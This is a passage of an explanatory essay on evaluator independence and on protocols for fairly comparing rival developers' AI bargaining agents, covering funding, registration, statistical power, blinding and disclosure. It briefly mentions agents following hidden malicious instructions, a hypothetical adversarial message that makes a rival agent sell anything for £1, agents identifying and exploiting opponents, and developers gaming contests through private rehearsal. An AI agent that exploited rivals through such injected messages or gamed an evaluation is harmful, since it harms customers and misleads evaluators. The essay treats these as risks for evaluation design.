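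Outside evaluators did no better than developers at reporting conflicts of interest. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research (another evaluator) and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero. Only three reports scored above zero, one from Cohere and two from Google, both developers. The outsiders weren't necessarily hiding something. One person who writes such reports told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators may lack time, or may think technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. Contracts like OpenAI's, which make their own terms confidential, could be another reason.

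Readers of most of these reports therefore couldn't have known whether the evaluator had no ties to the developer or depended heavily on it. Staufer and colleagues propose that every report come with an "audit card", a standard summary of who did the evaluation, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The card could be part of an existing document. Its main weakness is that readers would still have to trust what the evaluator wrote on it.

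Existing rules often don't call for disclosure about evaluators either. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only 8 called for disclosure of matters affecting an evaluator's integrity, and only 2 for disclosure of its access and resources.

### Government evaluators

A government body doesn't need fees from AI developers, so it avoids one of the main problems in Gujarat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest.

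AISI also limits its own discretion. Before it gets a new model, it designs its experiments, has them reviewed and drafts the report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the plan doesn't fix the final prompts and settings, which AISI adjusts once it has the model. Earlier sections showed how much such choices can change a comparison. AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring, so it can't tune a model to the tasks that determine its score. This doesn't ensure that every model gets the same amount of tuning, and AISI acknowledges that it still has to work out how unequal tuning affects comparisons between systems.

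The claim to have no conflicts is less convincing on access. AISI says it needs versions of models without their safety training, regular discussions with the company's engineers and enough time before release, and it depends on companies' cooperation for all three. It describes itself as a "constructive partner" to them. Some of its senior staff came from the labs, including chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The British government, AISI's parent, has also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, which makes it a potential customer of companies AISI tests.

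Governments may also care which country's companies win. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The White House had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates.

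The results may well be right, since DeepSeek's models also trailed the best American ones on many other tests at the time. But a government that wants its own companies to lead has the same kind of interest in the outcome as company A had in the bicycle sale. The Commerce Secretary probably would not have celebrated if DeepSeek's agents had proved the safest. A Chinese government institute that tested the same models would have the opposite interest, so readers could put more trust in any findings on which both evaluators agreed.

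National preference matters much less when a government compares two companies from its own country. CAISI has no obvious reason to want OpenAI's agent to beat Anthropic's, though an administration feuding with one of them might. AISI could be in a more awkward position if it compared London-based Google DeepMind with a developer that employs few people in Britain.

### Evaluators with a cause

Evaluators can also be too close to people who worry about AI. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for governments to use evaluations. To an opponent, these groups appear to be lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht cites a similar conflict involving Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations.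 Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some political support because of it.

These ties probably bias evaluators in a different direction than a developer's fee would. A funder that worries about dangerous AI may be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones. Leicht adds that the media like frightening findings and that developers often don't mind them, because a model that can scheme or hack also sounds impressive. Evaluators may therefore focus too much on the most dramatic things a model can do and too little on how often it would do them. Finding one price-fixing deal in 100 bicycle sales could get nearly the same headline as finding 50.

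None of this clearly favours A over B, but it could still make a comparison misleading, because evaluators will get more striking material from whichever company gives them more access. They may also go easier on a company they consider responsible. Readers can't easily check for such a preference, since it may leave no record, such as a payment or contract.

Leicht would prefer evaluators to become ordinary businesses with no political mission, while governments or civil society groups decide which tests to commission. This resembles the Gujarat system if developers don't choose or pay the evaluators. Otherwise, it would be more like the credit-rating industry, where being an ordinary business didn't keep S&P's ratings neutral once issuers were paying for them.

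### Choosing an evaluator for each test

No evaluator is independent in every way, so it may make sense to choose a different one for each kind of test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose criteria for choosing among government institutes, institutes working with hired experts, third parties with grants, and AI companies. They focus on who should create a test, but note that this is hard to separate from who should run it and interpret the results.

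The first step in choosing an evaluator is to find out who can do the testing. A test may require rare knowledge of the risk, skill with a particular testing method, classified information, deep access to a model or a lot of money. Any of these requirements can rule out some candidates. For example, a university can't build a test from secret weapons data, however neutral it is.

The second step is to choose among the remaining candidates. Speed matters more if the danger is urgent. If preventing it is especially important, the evaluator's incentives matter more, and a publicly accountable body should take a bigger role when companies and third parties both have other interests. Thurnherr and colleagues also ask whether, and how quickly, a public body would notice a bad test from a self-interested evaluator. The easier a bad test is to detect, the safer it is to let a company do the work.

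These criteria favour a government institute for testing whether a model gives detailed help with advanced biological weapons, because the work requires classified information and deep access. For some hacking tests done with ordinary access, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

The bicycle sale looks more like the hacking case. It requires no secrets and, with public models, no special access. Many groups could build it, and others could rerun it to check the results. Since both developers want to win, the criteria favor third parties that neither developer funds. The case for public funding or a public evaluator is stronger for a test of price-fixing, because developers might all prefer that nothing be reported. Choosing an evaluator is harder for an unreleased model, because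 the groups with the least stake in the result often can't get access.

The criteria include no rule for how much expertise to give up for more independence, so two sensible people could apply them and choose different evaluators. They also count independence from AI companies as an advantage of government institutes, but leave out a government's interest in its national firms. The paper suggests that institutes in countries with leading developers might run critical tests on behalf of other countries. That would save work and make access easier, but each institute would be reporting to other countries on its own country's companies. The paper's 15 authors include people from the UK institute and Apollo Research, both of which could benefit from more public support for evaluations.

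One of its proposals addresses the problem in METR's footnote. A public body could negotiate access on an evaluator's behalf, so the evaluator wouldn't have to stay on good terms with the company it was testing. The public body would also see the contracts. This would change who controls access, much as the common pool in Gujarat changed who controlled auditors' pay.

A developer could still refuse the public body unless the law required it to cooperate. By early September 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The Indian Express reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman who asked to co-sponsor the bill, complained that even reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack was still voluntary. Compulsory access would remove much of a developer's control over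 its evaluators. But if a government chose the evaluators, its preference for its own country's companies could influence the choice.

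## What rules would make a comparison credible, whoever runs it?

Readers can worry less about a host's motives if the host follows rules that leave it few choices and readers can check that it did. For example, suppose a third developer, company C, joins A and B, and the three companies' agents bargain over many used goods instead of one bicycle.

Much of the design already exists. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek bargain over items from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, and all 25 pairings used the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations. Agents could chat freely but had to make binding offers through a separate command, so a program could calculate each side's gain without a judge.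 In 200 of the listings, the buyer's limit was lower than the seller's, so a sensible agent would walk away.

### A protocol for three agents

Before the first scored sale, the host registers its plan on a public website that dates it and prevents later changes. The plan includes the question (whose agent gets its customer the better deal?), the exact version of each model, the scoring rule, the number of sales and a publication date. Someone with no connection to the host then picks the goods and price limits at random.

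The agents play matches, each consisting of two sales of the same item at the same limits. A's agent buys from B's in one sale and sells to it in the other, and the agent with the larger total gain wins the match. The agents swap roles because the seller took most of the gain in nearly all of Bergemann and colleagues' pairings. DeepSeek's model also ranked third of five as a buyer but last as a seller.

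A win rate can mislead on its own. An agent that causes nine in ten sales to fail and takes almost all the gain in the tenth would win most of the matches that had a winner, but earn its customers very little. The host should also register and report the average gain per sale, counting failed sales as zero.

Three developers make three pairs (A–B, A–C and B–C), and each pair plays in both role assignments, for six matchups. The host runs all six with each developer's own harness and again with a common one, for a total of 12. Games between copies of one model would add three matchups for each harness setting. They can't affect the ranking, but they show how much the seller's role is worth to each model. When OpenAI's o3 played itself, the seller got 67.7% of the gain, compared with 51.5% when DeepSeek's model played itself.

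| Rule | Distortion it blocks | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the plan | Choosing the measure or the stopping point after seeing results | Less freedom to pursue surprises | Private practice games before registration |
| Let each developer tune its own agent on an equal budget | A host setting up a rival's agent badly | Weeks of delay, and every developer has to cooperate | Unequal skill, and earlier training in bargaining |
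| Also use a common harness | Mistaking good software for a good model | Twice as many games | A harness that happens to suit one model |
| Swap roles and opponents | Picking the easier role or a weak opponent | More games | Opponents from outside the contest |
| Hide model names | Agents or judges favouring or targeting a company | Cleaning every message and log | Recognition by style |
| Use judges from several model families | A judge favouring its relatives | Higher fees, plus human checks | Biases that all the judges share |
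| Publish every run | Hiding losses and failed runs | Reviewing transcripts, and finding new goods for the next contest | Runs outside the registered plan |

The most serious gap in registration is that a developer can run practice games in private first. Registered drug trials showed much less sponsorship bias than others, but a drug company can't cheaply rehearse a trial. Company A could play thousands of games, learn that its agent does best with expensive goods, and then register a contest about expensive goods. It helps if an outsider picks the goods at random from a catalogue that A didn't choose. If a university ran the comparison, readers could use its bills from the developers to check roughly how many games it had played, but Company A wouldn't get a bill for using its own model.

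### How many games it takes

Suppose A's agent would win 55% of its matches against B's in the long run. To design a test for this, the host has to choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal agents and an 80% chance of detecting the 55%, which statisticians call 80% power. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula for the number of matches:

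N = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 783

The 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the two error rates, and the 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. Because the formula divides by the gap and then squares the result, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of matches.

With three pairs to compare, the risk of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that can correct for this with Holm's method. The software calculates a p-value for each pair, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two agents were equal. To count as significant, the smallest of the three p-values has to be below 1.7%, the next below 2.5% and the last below 5%. The correction covers every pair, including those a host might prefer not to report. To keep 80% power at the strictest threshold, the host needs 1,045 matches per pair.

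The last column below multiplies that number by 12 (three pairs × two sales per match × two harness settings), assuming that the registration names one harness setting as the main test.

| True win rate | Matches for a single pair | Matches per pair, corrected for three pairs | Sales in the whole protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 259 | 3,108 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,045 | 12,540 |
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,541 | 78,492 |
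| 51% | 19,620 | 26,171 | 314,052 |

A university could therefore detect a five-point edge with fewer negotiations than Bergemann and colleagues ran. It probably could not detect a one-point edge, and a claim to have found one in 1,000 games is not credible. Long simulations such as Andon Labs' vending business are too expensive for most outsiders to repeat this many times.

The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, which is false if the agents keep haggling over the same few bicycles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. If the same ratio held for the bargaining contest, 783 matches would provide only as much evidence as about 84 independent ones.

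The host should therefore use a new item for each match within a pair. Bergemann and colleagues' catalogue had 2,332 listings, enough to test for a 55% win rate but not for 52%. Repeating old items helps less than adding new ones. In an example of Miller's, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions would halve it. (Miller works at Anthropic, but readers can check the algebra themselves.)

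### Setting up each agent fairly

Evaluators often disagree about whether to give every model the same prompt or the prompt that suits it best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, has written a guide for third-party evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly recommends always scoring every model in the same way, but letting the purpose of the test determine how much to standardise prompts and settings. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for it isn't very informative. Evaluators who adjust a setup should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide is mostly about simpler tests than comparisons of agents, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

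The bargaining contest should use both a tuned setup and a common one, much as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, so readers can choose the result that suits their purpose.

For the tuned version, each developer might get two weeks, $20,000 in model fees and 200 practice items that don't appear in the contest. The host should count every developer's fees at list price. If B declines to take part, the host can use B's budget to tune B's agent and publish a log of what it tried. Equal budgets don't correct for differences in skill between the companies' engineers.

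The common version should arguably use a very simple harness. In Yang and colleagues' CodeClash tournaments, models wrote competing programs and could act only by typing commands into a terminal. Yang and colleagues avoided harnesses with more tools because developers often optimise those for particular models and tests. Bergemann and colleagues instead gave every model the same expert advice on bargaining, such as opening with an aggressive offer. This also treats the models equally, but it may narrow the gap between a model that would have found the strategy itself and one that wouldn't.

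Neither setup justifies claims about other kinds of contest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came first overall in CodeClash but only fourth at poker. The registration should limit the claim to bargaining over used goods, unless the host also tests other kinds of contest.

### Can agents recognise one another?

An agent that knows its opponent might exploit a known weakness. In the listings where no sensible deal was possible, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss-making price in 11.5% of its sales to o3, compared with 2.3% across all buyers. A buyer that knew it was facing GPT-4.1 would have good reason to keep pushing for a lower price. Knowing a partner's identity can change what a model does. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models explained maths problems more effectively when they knew which model would read the explanation, and the accuracy of weaker partners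 improved by up to 10%.

Removing names from the messages is easy, but an agent may still recognise its opponent's style. The evidence is mixed. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. Their accuracy was about 10%, no better than chance, and they guessed a GPT or Claude model at least 94% of the time. Choi and colleagues found that models recognised their own family fairly well but struggled with others. Their accuracy with other models was 33.8% when the other model's outputs could have been in the guesser's training data and 14.9% when the model was too new for that.

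More recently, Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, got very different results with short analyses of political statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose among four model families, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. It was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled ones. Llama 3.3 did no better than chance without examples and reached only 38.7% with them.

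These studies don't necessarily conflict. Bai and colleagues used older models and more varied texts, and their models had the harder task of naming the exact version. The jump to 99.6% is the most worrying result for a bargaining contest, because an agent that remembers hundreds of earlier matches has plenty of examples to learn from. So the host should wipe the agents' memories between matches. But the host can't stop a developer from training its agent on rivals' transcripts beforehand.

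None of the three studies tested recognition in price negotiations, where messages may be shorter and more alike. But an agent's strategy can also reveal its identity. As a seller, o3 typically opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. Buyers couldn't see the minimum, but they could look up market prices, so an unusually high opening price might have been enough to identify o3.

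Dietrich thinks that hiding a model's identity completely would require paraphrasing its text as well as removing names. In a negotiation, paraphrasing could damage the result, because an agent's wording may be part of why it bargains well. It seems better to leave the wording alone and measure how well the blinding worked. After each match, the host could ask both agents which company's agent they had faced. The host could also reveal the names in a random tenth of matches and see whether the results differ.

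*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) also compared visible and hidden names, in a system that analyses political statements. According to Dietrich's summary, hiding the names reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Hiding them in only one part of the system was misleading, because biases in different parts had been cancelling each other out. The bargaining contest would therefore need to remove names from logs, tool descriptions and error messages as well as from the chat.

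### Judging what the agents said

Deciding whether an agent lied about a competing offer still takes a judge. Because AI judges tend to favour text from their own model family, the host should use several judges from families outside the contest. It should also give them the agent's instructions and the facts of the sale.

The choice of judges may not affect the ranking much. *SNEAK* (2026), which tests whether models can communicate with an ally without leaking a secret, compared judges from three model families. The judges ranked the models in very similar orders, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. They agreed less with people, at 0.61 for how well the ally understood and 0.39 for how much of the secret leaked. Three judges can make the same mistake, so people should check a random sample of the verdicts, as the international network also recommends.

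### Three ways to organise the work

A developer could register the protocol, run it itself and pay an outside group to repeat it. This makes good use of the developer's money and skill, and it is the only one of the three arrangements a company could start tomorrow without asking anyone. But the repeat has to be large enough. A university that replayed 100 matches between two agents would usually fail to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even one, and A could then describe the result as "consistent" with its own. The outside group should also choose which pair to repeat, because A would presumably pick its safest win.

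Alternatively, the three developers could design the contest together, with a neutral referee. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once household income reached about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, which explained much of the disagreement.

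Rival developers who designed a comparison together would be good at spotting each other's tricks, and the loser would have little reason to complain about rules it had accepted. But Kahneman and Killingsworth were scholars working with existing data, and neither stood to lose customers. Drug companies almost never run trials jointly with a competitor. The referee should choose the questions and let the companies negotiate only the methods, because all three might otherwise leave out a test for price-fixing.

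A third party could instead run the contest with money from a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading AI companies each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what a large American company pays its auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

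A voluntary fund paid for by AI companies would resemble the common pool that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful, except that Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit. AI companies could stop contributing after a bad report. The largest company would contribute the most, so it would have the most influence if it threatened to leave. Asking companies for five years' money in advance would reduce both problems. The fund's managers shouldn't need the contributors' approval for each study.

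Joint design probably produces the fairest setup for an ordinary question about whose agents bargain better. The pooled fund seems better for finding faults that all the developers share. When a comparison includes an unreleased model, that model's developer may be the only realistic host, but its rivals would then have to either trust it to set up their agents or send engineers to help.

### Replies and dangerous findings

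Whoever hosts the contest should show the draft report to each developer, who may notice that its agent was running with a broken tool. Staufer and colleagues say an evaluation report should describe how to request corrections. Along with the draft, each developer could get all the transcripts, including those from games between its rivals. It would have two weeks to point out errors and write a response, which the host would publish with the report. The host would decide what to change and list every change. If a developer didn't answer in time, the host would publish the report anyway.

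Correcting faults can also bias the results. B will complain about a fault that cost its agent money but not about one that helped it, so fixing only what companies complain about favours whoever complains most. A and C should therefore see B's games too. If the host reruns any matches because of a fault, it should rerun every match the fault could have affected and publish both sets of results.

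Some findings could do harm if the host published them in full. Suppose A's agent discovers a message that makes B's agent sell anything for £1. Publishing the exact words would let strangers rob B's customers, but if B decided when to publish, the finding might never come out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators be as open as possible by default and enable others to repeat their work. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the piece notes an exception for "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive details such as ways to get round a model's safeguards.

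A practice from computer security could limit the delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In the bargaining contest, the host could immediately report that the trick exists, how often it worked and how it affected the scores. It would tell B the exact words, and tell A and C as well if the trick also worked on their agents. After 90 days, it would publish the words whether or not B had fixed the problem. In the meantime, it could post a digital fingerprint of the withheld transcripts, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them.

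A fixed deadline puts pressure on B but may leave its customers exposed, because retraining a model can take longer than repairing ordinary software. An extension may sometimes be justified, but someone other than the host and the developers should grant it, state how long it lasts, and publish the reason.

### What a university could do now

A small academic group could follow most of these rules with released models and ordinary accounts. It could register the plan, use a common harness, swap roles, hide names, use judges from several model families, publish every run and offer developers a right of reply. Yang and colleagues have released their code and game logs. If a sale cost 50 cents in fees, all 12,540 sales would cost about $6,300, though agents that reason at length could cost several times more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* invites funding proposals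 for reproducible environments in which many advanced agents interact.

An outside group would first need to check the developers' terms of use. It could try the harnesses that companies sell to the public, but only the developers could supply their own engineers' tuning. Outsiders would also need the developers' permission to test unreleased models, read an agent's full private reasoning or run a model with some of its filters switched off. A developer could probably help most easily by promising to keep the tested version available for a year, so that another group could repeat the contest.
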